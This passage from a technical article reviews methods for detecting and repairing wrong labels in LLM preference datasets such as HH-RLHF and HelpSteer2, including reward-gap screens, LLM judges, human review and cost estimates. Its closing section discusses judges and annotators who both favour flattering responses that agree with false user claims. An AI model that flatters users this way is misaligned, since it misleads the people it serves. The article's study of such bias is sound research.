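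They measured the win-tie rate and the average reward. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which the cleaned-data model's response beat or tied with that of the model trained on the original data. GPT-4o compared each pair of responses in both orders. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model not used in the cleaning, scored each model's responses to give the average reward. The table shows the average reward, with the win-tie rate in brackets.

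| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o, removal | 6.113 (49.0%) | 4.189 (67.5%) | 6.928 (73.0%) | 5.657 (47.0%) |
| GPT-4o, flipping | 5.766 (57.0%) | 3.991 (58.5%) | 5.745 (62.5%) | 5.300 (51.5%) |
| Majority vote, removal | 7.287 (70.5%) | 4.253 (65.0%) | 8.478 (77.0%) | 6.834 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, flipping | 7.010 (69.5%) | 4.028 (63.5%) | 3.179 (55.0%) | 5.458 (49.5%) |

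Removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged raised the average reward on three datasets, though only slightly on two of them, and lowered it on HelpSteer2. Flipping their labels lowered it on all four. Majority-vote removal gave the highest average reward of all 13 methods on every dataset.

Yeh and Li also tested majority-vote removal with seven other training algorithms and four other base models, making 12 settings per dataset including the original. The average reward rose in all 12 settings on HH-RLHF, 11 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 10 on UltraFeedback and 8 on HelpSteer2. This is good evidence that the method helps on the first two datasets. They tested GPT-4o's cleaning only in the original setting.

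### Why removal beat flipping

Five of the rules have both a removal and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them. Yeh and Li explain that flipping fixes only plain mislabelling, while many flagged pairs have other faults.

To check, they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Models tend to give generic or made-up answers to these prompts, and swapping which of two such answers is preferred achieves nothing. Some of the flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them made them wrong.

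Djuhera and colleagues found something similar when they had a language model rate prompts. It rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts average or worse, compared with less than 25% in each of the four other datasets they examined.

Removal may have done better than flipping because it discards poor prompts. That doesn't explain why removal with GPT-4o did so badly on HelpSteer2, which should have had plenty of poor prompts to remove.

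### Why the committee beat the judge

Yeh and Li argue that the committee succeeds because it has several judges. They read 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the majority vote disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. GPT-4o kept about half of the pairs with two harmful responses. They argue that the committee tends to split on such pairs and is therefore more likely to remove them.

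The arithmetic suggests the opposite. The committee removes a pair only if at least four of its six members vote against the label, so a three-three split keeps it. If each member votes at random, the chance of removal is

$$\frac{15 + 6 + 1}{64} \approx 34\%$$

where the numerator counts the ways to get four, five or six votes against the label. A single judge choosing at random removes 50%. If the members' votes are correlated, the committee's figure moves towards 50% but cannot exceed it. The committee would remove more of these pairs than GPT-4o only if its members tended to side against the label, or if GPT-4o often gave both responses the same score, which keeps the pair. With independent votes, GPT-4o would need to tie on at least 31% of them. Yeh and Li report no evidence of either.

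Pairs with two harmful responses may also be too rare in HH-RLHF to matter much. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of responses in 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF and 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF. In HH-RLHF, it rated the chosen response unsafe in 6.6% of pairs, so at most 6.6% had two unsafe responses. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it rated the chosen response unsafe in 82.2% of pairs and the rejected response safe in 2.1%, so at least 80% had two unsafe responses. These ratings come from one small model, but they suggest that the problem mainly affects PKU-SafeRLHF.

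A judge that only compares the two responses can't do much about pairs in which both are unsafe. If 80 of 100 pairs are like this and the judge flags half of those 80, removing the flagged pairs leaves 40 unsafe pairs among at most 60, so at least two thirds of the remaining pairs still have no acceptable response.

GPT-4o was not clearly a worse judge than the committee's members. Liu and colleagues report scores on seven benchmarks for GPT-4o and four of the committee's six reward models. GPT-4o averaged 70.4, and the four reward models' averages ranged from 67.4 to 73.8. On the benchmark closest to this task, which uses human preferences, GPT-4o scored 67.7 and the best of the four scored 64.2.

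The committee's advantage could come from combining several verdicts or from using reward models instead of a prompted language model. PrefCleanBench doesn't show which, because it includes neither a panel of language-model judges nor a single external reward model. Adding more language models may not be enough. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight models matched human labels less well than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences.

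### GPT-4o as cleaner and referee

GPT-4o both cleaned the data and judged the comparisons behind the win-tie rate, using the same prompt. This could make its cleaning look more effective than it is. If GPT-4o favored long answers, for example, it would flag pairs in which annotators chose the shorter response. A model trained on the remaining pairs would then write longer answers, which GPT-4o would prefer, so the win-tie rate would rise even if people saw no improvement.

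The results show little sign that GPT-4o favoured models trained on data it had filtered. On HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, these models won or tied less than half the time, even with GPT-4o as the judge. On UltraFeedback, the win-tie rate was 67.5%, but the average reward barely changed, so some favouritism is possible there.

Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. They report high agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, but they don't give the value. They used responses from a model trained on data cleaned by majority vote, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4o favours models trained on data it selected.

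### Why 50% is not the break-even point

More seriously, the win-tie rate counts ties as successes. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts and split the rest, each has a win-tie rate of 65%. Yeh and Li do not report ties separately, so the break-even point is unknown.

Results on UltraFeedback hint that the break-even win-tie rate might be near 64%. All 13 methods had win-tie rates between 58% and 69% on this dataset, with a mean of 64%, although 10 of them lowered the average reward. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so if the break-even rate is near 64%, all 13 rates are compatible with cleaning having made no difference.

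Across all four datasets, 45 of the 52 win-tie rates are above 50%, but the average reward rose in only 22 cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, flipping the labels contradicted by all six reward models' scores lowered the average reward from 6.318 to 3.201, yet the resulting model had a win-tie rate of 55.5%.

### Results from single training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data with different random seeds gives somewhat different results. Yeh and Li report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how large a difference in results has to be before it reflects more than the random seed. NeurIPS, where they presented the work, asks researchers whether they report error bars. Yeh and Li answered yes and pointed to scores from other reward models. Those scores are useful, but they come from grading the same trained models again, so they don't measure how much results would vary between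 training runs.

One result on PKU-SafeRLHF is particularly hard to explain. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models vote against lowered the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273, while removing every pair that a majority votes against raised it to 8.478. Majority removal deletes all the pairs that unanimous removal does, plus others, so deleting the most suspect pairs alone should not do so much harm.

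The HelpSteer2 results are also odd. When Yeh and Li used the reward models trained on the dataset itself, removing 10% of pairs gave an average reward of 5.657 and removing 20% gave 6.534. All their HelpSteer2 results for Llama3-8B with DPO are either below 5.83 or above 6.40. This gap might come from training that sometimes goes well and sometimes badly, since a gradual effect of data quality would be unlikely to produce it.

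GPT-4o's removals put it in the lower group, so its poor result on HelpSteer2 may be partly bad luck. By the same reasoning, its gains of 0.11 on HH-RLHF and 0.08 on UltraFeedback may be luck too.

Some of the other methods also had an advantage over the judge. For methods that remove or flip a fixed share of pairs, Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result. They chose the share using the same scores as in the final comparison, and they weren't consistent about which score they used to choose it. On UltraFeedback, they reported the 20% version of one method because it had the best win-tie rate, although removing 10% gave a higher average reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they reported the 20% version of the same method, although removing 40% gave a better win-tie rate.

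GPT-4o had no such tuning, although requiring a larger lead for a flag might have improved its results considerably. The majority vote wasn't tuned this way either, so tuning doesn't explain why it did better than GPT-4o.

### Checking the gains with other reward models

Yeh and Li had two more reward models, QRM and OffsetBias, score the trained models' responses. The table shows the average reward without cleaning and after GPT-4o's removals. Each reward model has its own scale, and higher is better on all three.

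| Dataset | URM (main results) | QRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 → 6.113 | 0.656 → 0.670 | −4.961 → −4.934 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 → 4.189 | 0.563 → 0.558 | −4.714 → −4.712 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 → 6.928 | 0.670 → 0.688 | −6.424 → −6.202 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 → 5.657 | 0.730 → 0.702 | −3.889 → −4.321 |

The gain on UltraFeedback almost disappears. QRM scored the model trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback above all 13 alternatives, including majority-vote removal. On the other three datasets, both reward models' scores change in the same direction as the main results. Both reward models graded the same trained models, so this agreement rules out a quirk of one reward model but not an unlucky training run.

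Majority-vote removal came first in six of the eight new comparisons. But the committee and the reward models that graded the results may favour similar responses. Yeh and Li chose the committee from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on that leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data. Three of the six committee members are versions of Gemma 2 27B, and one of those uses the same QRM design as one of the graders. This is the same circularity as with GPT-4o, except that here it benefits the committee.

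The win-tie rate is a partial check because its judge, GPT-4o, is not one of these reward models. On this measure, majority-vote removal came first only on HelpSteer2. Its win-tie rates were still respectable, at 65% to 77%, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than the average rewards suggest.

### Improving a model without improving its labels

The two tag-based methods don't use the responses or labels. Even so, keeping only the 6,000 HH-RLHF prompts with the most tags, less than 4% of the training data, gave an average reward of 6.720, compared with 6.113 for removing the data GPT-4o selected. The same method also scored higher than GPT-4o's removals on PKU-SafeRLHF (7.034 against 6.928) and HelpSteer2 (6.518 against 5.657).

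A higher reward therefore doesn't show that a method found wrong labels. The method may have removed uninformative prompts, or the model may have done better with less DPO training. One way to find out is to remove the same number of pairs at random, as Nahum and colleagues did with text classifiers, but PrefCleanBench doesn't include this control.

Without verified labels, the evaluation also can't measure the judge's sensitivity or false-flag rate. A method that catches most of the wrong labels could get the same score as one that catches few but removes many poor prompts. Yeh and Li suggest building a benchmark with some verified labels.

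### A test with random removal

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback, using either all the training pairs or a subset. They chose the subset at random, as a control, or by GPT-4's scores, an outside reward model, or their own method, which depends on the model being trained. A language model then compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training.

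The table shows win rates for two models on two sets of test prompts. Each subset contains 64% of the pairs.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, Vicuna-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 73.8% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Random | 75.9% | 68.1% | 64.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 52.2% |
| Outside reward model | 83.8% | 76.9% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
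| Model-specific | 87.1% | 86.9% | 71.5% | 67.2% |

For Llama, selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores beat both random selection and using all the data. For Qwen, it made no difference on AlpacaEval and was worse than random selection on Vicuna-Bench. Selecting pairs with the outside reward model beat using all the data in all four comparisons, which fits the success of reward models in PrefCleanBench.

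This test differs somewhat from flagging wrong labels, because UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, and selecting by those scores can't reveal GPT-4's own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the thresholds of the model-specific method, which gave it an advantage.

### Whether selected pairs help individually

Zhang and colleagues also examined the value of individual pairs. Retraining a model without each pair in turn would be far too expensive, so they started from a standard approximation called the influence function. In its simplified form, the influence of a pair $d$ is

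$$\text{influence}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on that pair, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on a separate set of validation pairs, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step on $d$ lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ if the influence is positive and raises it if the influence is negative.

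They calculated this for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and two small models, then divided the pairs into three equal groups and continued training the models on each. The lowest third made the models worse at ranking test pairs. The highest third helped at first but led to overfitting, in which the models became very confident about some pairs at the expense of others. The middle third improved the models steadily.

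The influence of a pair depends on the model, and the model-specific method selected different pairs for different models. The selections overlapped more within a model family than between families. A judge given only the prompt and responses can't account for these differences between models, which may be one reason GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen.

Influence measures how useful a pair is for training, not whether its label is correct. A correctly labelled pair on an unusual topic may have little influence, and a wrongly labelled pair may have a lot if the validation labels contain the same kind of mistake. Pairs with low scores may still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama only on the pairs their method rejected, the model still beat its starting version on 61% of AlpacaEval prompts.

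### Other tests of filtering

To avoid relying on a biased evaluator, Djuhera and colleagues tested models on 14 benchmarks with set answers, such as maths problems and coding tasks. They drew pairs from five preference datasets and filtered them in several ways. The baseline was unfiltered TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
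| Mixture filtered only by a reward model's agreement with the label | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture filtered by prompt quality and task, but not by label | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Mixture filtered by all three | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Filtering by label agreement alone gave worse results than the baseline, especially in maths, where Llama's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 22.66 to 13.82. Adding the label filter to the other two filters raised the average by more than three points for both models. Checking labels seems to help when combined with other filters, but it can make the mix of tasks uneven if used alone. The mixtures also differ from TuluDPO in where their pairs come from, so the comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

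Other tests have found small or inconsistent effects. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), removing pairs with a small margin between the responses made little difference to DPO overall and helped only some starting models. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed suspect HH-RLHF pairs and improved preference-prediction accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. The gain that Liu and colleagues got from filtering with language-model judges alone was also small, at 0.1 points.

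A current judge might do better than GPT-4o did in PrefCleanBench, but nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark with one. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 59.8% on JudgeBench and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.4%, so a newer judge should wrongly flag far fewer pairs with checkable answers. The improvement would probably be smaller on everyday conversations, based on the MT-Bench scores given earlier.

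## Judging only suspicious pairs and bringing in people

A judge's flags are more often right when more of the labels it checks are wrong. A data cleaner can therefore screen the whole dataset with a method that takes little compute, such as a small reward model, and send only the most suspicious pairs to the judge.

Suppose 10% of 100,000 labels are wrong, and the error rate is 20% among the 20,000 pairs that the screen ranks as most suspicious. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 20% would flag 3,200 of the 4,000 wrong labels in this pool and 3,200 of the 16,000 correct ones. Half of its flags would be right, compared with 31% if it judged the whole dataset, and it would need a fifth as many calls. But the other 6,000 wrong labels are outside the pool, so the screen and the judge together would catch only 32% of the errors.

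### Reward gaps

An early screen for preference labels used reward models trained on the noisy labels themselves. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the training pairs in a different order. For every pair, they averaged the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores:

$$\text{reward gap} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big]$$

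This can work because most labels are right. A reward model learns the general pattern and fits labels less well when they contradict that pattern. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative gap, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

In the pair with a gap of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one gives several sensible strategies. Another pair has a gap of almost zero because both responses ask what kind of running programme the user wants. In a third pair, with a gap of 9.16, the chosen response refuses to give a singer's home address and the rejected one provides it.

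Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set, sorted its pairs by reward gap and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. Nearly every call for the highest group would therefore only confirm the existing label.

They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved the models. Models trained on the next two tenths did little better than chance. This shows that the labels in the lowest two tenths conflict with the rest of the dataset. Mistakes would cause this, but so would a minority of annotators with different preferences.

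Flipping the lowest 10% before training the reward model improved the final chat model on harmlessness but not on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 preferred its responses to the baseline's on 66% of harmlessness prompts and the baseline's on 10%, with ties on the rest. On helpfulness prompts, each model won 20%. The published version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024), also converts the gap into a soft label, $\sigma(\text{gap})$. The study question would get a soft label of 0.003, which almost completely reverses the original label, and the running question would get 0.5.

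### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Song and colleagues built a screen that needs no training. It measures how much similar labelled pairs, shown as examples, change a model's probability of a given label. For each pair in HH-RLHF, the procedure is:

1. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that similar texts lie close together, finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
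2. Qwen3.5-9B reads the conversation and both responses in random order, and a script records the probability it gives to the labelled choice.
3. The script repeats this 15 times, each time starting with one of the neighbouring pairs and its label as a worked example.
4. The script averages the changes in log probability and compares the result with those of the neighbours.

In symbols, the average change $e_i$ and the final score $A_i$ are

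$$e_i = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j}\big[\log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{example } j) - \log P(\text{label}_i)\big], \qquad A_i = \frac{e_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $e$ over the pair and its neighbours. If the model gives a label a 50% chance by itself and 20% after one example, that example contributes $\log 0.2 - \log 0.5$, or about −0.92.

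A very low score means similar pairs make the label look unlikely. A very high score is also suspicious, because it usually means the model gave the label a low probability without the examples, which left them a lot of room to raise it. Song and colleagues therefore selected the 8,500 training pairs (5.3% of the dataset) whose scores were farthest from the median in either direction.

Each of these pairs then went to Gemini 3.1 Pro together with the neighbouring pair that had most lowered the probability of its label. In an example from the test split, a user who has had a few drinks thinks they are fine to drive. The chosen response suggests trying to drive as a test, while the rejected one advises against driving drunk and offers to call an Uber. In the neighbouring pair, a user wants help cheating their way out of a drink-driving charge, and the chosen response refuses. Gemini judged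 the first pair's label wrong.

The neighbour gives the judge a concrete standard for comparison, but the prompt has two weaknesses. It includes the labels, which may influence Gemini's verdict. It also puts harmlessness above helpfulness for every pair, although annotators labelled part of HH-RLHF for helpfulness alone. However, its instruction to leave the label alone when neither response is clearly better or both are poor should prevent some meaningless flags.

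### What the screen found and what it missed

Gemini returned a verdict on 8,485 of the 8,500 pairs and found the suspicious pair at fault in 32.4% of them. When Song and colleagues put 1,490 random pairs through the same process, Gemini found 14.9% at fault. The screen therefore slightly more than doubled the share of errors in the pairs given to Gemini.

The suspicious pool also left out most of the wrong labels. If 14.9% of the whole training set is mislabelled by Gemini's standard, that is about 24,000 pairs, and the pool contained 2,750 of them, or one in nine. Gemini also judged some of the neighbouring pairs to be mislabelled, which brought the total to 3,873, or about one in six.

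In a smaller audit, Gemini found fault with 32.1% of the pairs in the low tail and 36.6% in the high tail, compared with 12.0% of pairs the screen had not selected. Someone who can check only a few pairs can use a stricter cutoff. On the test split, checking the 100 most suspicious pairs turned up 53 wrong labels, including neighbours, while checking 448 turned up 191.

The method also worked on HelpSteer2's ratings. Among responses with the top helpfulness score, Song and colleagues looked for ones that made the model worse at predicting similar top-rated responses, then paired them with similar low-rated responses. Gemini confirmed an inconsistency in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random control. In one inconsistent pair, a list of sources for a student project had the top score despite unverifiable citations, while a similar answer with invented statistics had a 1.

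Scoring all of HH-RLHF took 9.7 hours on an A100 GPU. The best alternative Song and colleagues tested was training the model with DPO for 600 steps, about half a pass through the data, and ranking the pairs by their loss. The loss ranked a pair that Gemini had found at fault as more suspicious than one it had not 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% for their own score. A pair's DPO loss is high when the chosen response has a lower implicit reward than the rejected one, so ranking by loss is also a way of screening pairs by their reward gap.

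Song and colleagues object that the loss is available only after the training run that the audit should inform. But a trial run takes 8 to 12 GPU-hours, about as long as computing their score, so doing one first is usually practical. For most datasets, the reward gap looks like the simpler and probably better screen.

The judge still adds information after the screen has picked out suspicious pairs. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on all the original labels and checked, near the end of training, how often it ranked the chosen response higher. It did so for 71% of a clean sample, 64% of the suspicious pairs that Gemini had cleared and 36% of those whose labels Gemini had judged faulty. The model usually preferred the rejected response in this last group even though it had trained on those labels, but it may simply share some of Gemini's preferences.

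### Three judges on the same suspicious pairs

Song and colleagues repeated the judging on the test split with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three judges agreed on 60–68% of 448 suspicious pairs, and all three agreed on 48%.

The judges' agreement is not much better than chance. Gemini judged the label wrong in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. If the judges gave random verdicts at these rates, any two would agree on 53–57% of comparisons, and all three would agree on 33%.

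The judges mostly disagree about which labels are wrong. Differences in how sure each judge must be before calling a label wrong can explain only a small part of the disagreement, though Song and colleagues consider them the main cause. If Claude differed from Gemini only in needing to be surer, Gemini would also reject every label that Claude rejected, and the two would agree on 87% of pairs.

The 191 pairs were ones that Gemini had found at fault or others from the same comparisons. At least two judges found 118 of them at fault, and all three agreed on only 38. If a dataset is cleaned using one judge's verdicts, the result will therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge, at least for the suspicious pairs.

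### Retraining on the screened data

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of HH-RLHF. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the model gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward. The last column uses a test set in which they flipped or removed the labels that Gemini flagged as wrong.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy, original test labels | Accuracy, repaired test labels |
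|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Wrong labels removed | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| Suspicious pairs removed without a judge | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% |
| Wrong labels flipped, pairs with two faulty responses removed | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% |

Repairing the labels gave the best result, but removing every suspicious pair without using a judge achieved two thirds of that gain on the original test labels and 90% of it on the repaired ones. This discarded 8,344 pairs, including thousands that Gemini had cleared. In all versions, Song and colleagues protected the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from removal, because a pair with no close neighbours can look contradictory just because it is unusual.

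The gains are too small to rank the treatments with confidence. The improvement from 68.45% to 68.96% amounts to about 44 of 8,535 test pairs. The table shows one full run per version, and a second run on the repaired data, using an earlier build of the training code, reached only 68.55%, which is below both kinds of removal. Song and colleagues also list the base model at 68.54%, but this figure is hard to compare because implicit rewards are all zero before DPO training begins.

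They repeated the last fifth of training on both the original and the repaired data, with five random seeds each. On the repaired test set, the models trained on repaired data were only 0.15 points more accurate on average. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, they were 3.6 points more accurate, and each of them beat every model trained on the original data. The model clearly learned something from the repairs, but Gemini chose both the training and the test corrections, and nobody collected new human labels to check either. The experiment also lacks a version with the same number of pairs removed at random.

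### Human labels as a guide for judges

People can check individual suspicious pairs, or they can provide labels that guide the judge on a much larger pool. Liu and colleagues took the second approach for their Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

The human-verified set came from fewer than 20 annotators, who could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. For questions of fact, they had to search. They discarded a pair if they could not tell which response was better. Each annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes.

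The guided labelling ran for eight rounds. In each round, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from the judges and tested it on the human-verified pairs. They then searched the unverified pool for pairs similar to those on which the reward model had done badly. If $p$ is the probability the reward model gave to the human label, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

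A mistake therefore added eight new pairs, a hesitant correct answer ($p = 0.6$) four, and a confident correct answer ($p = 0.9$) one. A group of language-model judges labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, Liu and colleagues first checked each label against the best reward model. They kept the label without further checks if the model agreed with it, and otherwise sent the pair to the judges.

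The next table shows how often different ways of labelling matched the human-verified labels.

| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Judges with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

People using tools produced the reference labels, so the comparison probably favours methods that combine people and models. Still, the similar examples added six or seven points, and they require little extra work once the human labels exist.

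Human checks also improved the reward model more when annotators had better support. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw notes on the task and the qualities to look for, and 3.2 points when they had the full protocol and tools. Sending suspicious pairs to hurried annotators without these aids may therefore achieve very little.

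### What happened to the discarded pairs

Liu and colleagues' improvement from flipping discarded pairs, described earlier, depended on the human guidance. The table gives average benchmark scores after eight rounds on an earlier version of the dataset. The model trained on the original labels scored 72.2.

| Filtering method | Filtered data only | With discarded pairs flipped and added |
|---|---|---|
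| Judges and reward model, no human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Human-guided | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The flipped pairs raised the score in every round with human guidance, but without it they lowered the score in most of the earlier rounds and barely raised it in the last.

The precision of the flips explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues had people check samples of the pairs that different reward models would flip. The checkers agreed with 57–61% of the flips proposed by older reward models, and with 92% when the filter combined the best reward model with one trained only on human-verified labels. Under the earlier precision rule, a data cleaner should remove the pairs that the older models would flip and flip those that the combined filter selects.

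Liu and colleagues caution that they did not rigorously verify the flipped pairs and that some of the discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless. Anyone who copies the method should keep the discarded pairs and their original labels so that a later auditor can restore them.

### Human labels where the model is least reliable

In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) sent people the pairs that a model had probably mislabelled. They first had GPT-4o label every pair in an unlabelled set, then trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the pairs by reward gap.

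The method keeps GPT-4o's labels for pairs at the top of the ranking, where the reward model strongly agrees with them. At the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees most strongly, the method flips the labels without human review. If it keeps labels with a gap above +3, for instance, it flips those with a gap below −3. People label the pairs just above the lower cutoff, where the evidence against GPT-4o's label is strong but less decisive.

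Xu and colleagues trained the next reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times so that the human labels still had an influence among the much larger number of GPT-4o labels. They then ranked the pairs again and repeated the process. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, it reached 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the pairs, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o.

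The gains came from combining several steps. In a test starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without giving them extra weight or excluding the doubtful middle of the ranking gave 75.8%. The full method, which did both, reached 87.7%. The choice of pairs also mattered, since the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs produced only a small improvement.

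Xu and colleagues used the resulting labels to train a chat model with DPO. Its responses beat those of the model before preference training 58.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for a model trained on GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% for one trained on human labels for every pair.

However, no new annotators took part in these tests, so the 89.6% accuracy and 6% labelling effort are best read as results from a simulation. The "human" labels came from the datasets, and Xu and colleagues had first flipped those that conflicted with a reward model's predictions (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR). They then treated the altered labels as correct in both training and testing. This makes the labels easier for another reward model to learn, because those that did not fit the first model have already been flipped. The altered labels did produce a better chat model than the originals, with a win rate of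 55.7% compared with 51.0%, so many of the flips were probably right.

### A routing rule for 100,000 pairs

A data cleaner can combine these ideas as follows. The leads are on the 10-point scale used earlier, averaged over both orders.

1. Have people relabel 400 random pairs, to estimate the dataset's error rate and the judge's accuracy.
2. Rank all pairs by reward gap, using a reward model or a short trial run of DPO, and select the lowest 20%.
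3. Judge the selected pairs in both orders without showing the labels, and ask whether either response is acceptable.
4. Remove pairs with two unacceptable responses. Keep the label if the judge agrees with it, changes its verdict with the order or prefers the rejected response by less than 2 points.
5. Send pairs with a lead of at least 2 but below 4 to people, and let them answer that neither response is better. Remove the pairs on which they give that answer.
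6. Flip pairs with a lead of 4 or more, provided that people confirm enough of the flips in a sample of 100. Otherwise, send these pairs to people too, or remove them.

The table compares the estimated cost of this approach with that of judging every pair. It assumes that 10% of all labels are wrong, that the pairs the screen selects have twice the overall error rate, and that the judge has the hypothetical sensitivity and false-flag rates from the earlier threshold example. The judge is GPT-5.4, at the prices given earlier, with 500 output tokens per call. The table also assumes that a GPU-hour costs $3 and that human labels are always right and cost $0.50 each, within the range of $0.10 to $0.70 that Liu and colleagues report.

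| Step | Screen first | Judge every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit, 400 pairs | $200 | $200 |
| Screen, about 6 GPU-hours | $18 | None |
| Judge, both orders | 20,000 pairs, $400 | 100,000 pairs, $2,000 |
| Sample of proposed flips | $50 | $50 |
| People check leads of 2 to 4 | 1,840 pairs, $920 | 6,600 pairs, $3,300 |
| Total | $1,588 | $5,550 |
| Wrong labels left | 7.8% | 4.9% |

Having people label everything would cost $50,000. Having three people vote on each pair the judge sends them would add $1,840 to the first total and $6,600 to the second.

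The first column is probably optimistic, because a judge may tend to flag the same correct labels as the screen. In the tests by Song and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B disagreed with the label on 53% of the suspicious test pairs that Gemini had cleared, compared with 35% of the whole test split. The judge's false-flag rate is therefore probably higher among suspicious pairs, and the audit should measure it separately there.

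At these prices, a developer who can afford about $5,500 should judge every pair, because the screen misses more than half of the wrong labels. The screen is more useful when the judge is expensive. With GPT-6.2 Astra, it would cut the judging cost from $5,600 to $1,120. It also makes better use of a fixed budget for human review, because 65% of the pairs people receive would need correcting, compared with 45% without the screen.

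## Errors the judge shares with the labels or adds to them

The earlier example of hard pairs showed that cleaning works less well when the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. Shared biases can also cause this. If both favor flattering responses, the judge will tend to accept labels that wrongly reward flattery, and those labels will stay in the data. The judge can also have biases that the annotators lacked, which lead it to systematically flag correct labels as wrong. A single figure for precision or sensitivity doesn't reveal either problem.

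### When everyone likes the same wrong answer

In 200 of the 1,000 pairs in the next example, the user makes a false claim, and one response corrects it while the other flatters the user by agreeing. The correction is always better, but annotators chose the flattering response in 80 of these pairs. The judge prefers the flattering response 70% of the time, whichever one the annotator chose. On the other 800 pairs, it has the same sensitivity of 80% and false-flag rate of 20% as before.

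| | Flattery pairs | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
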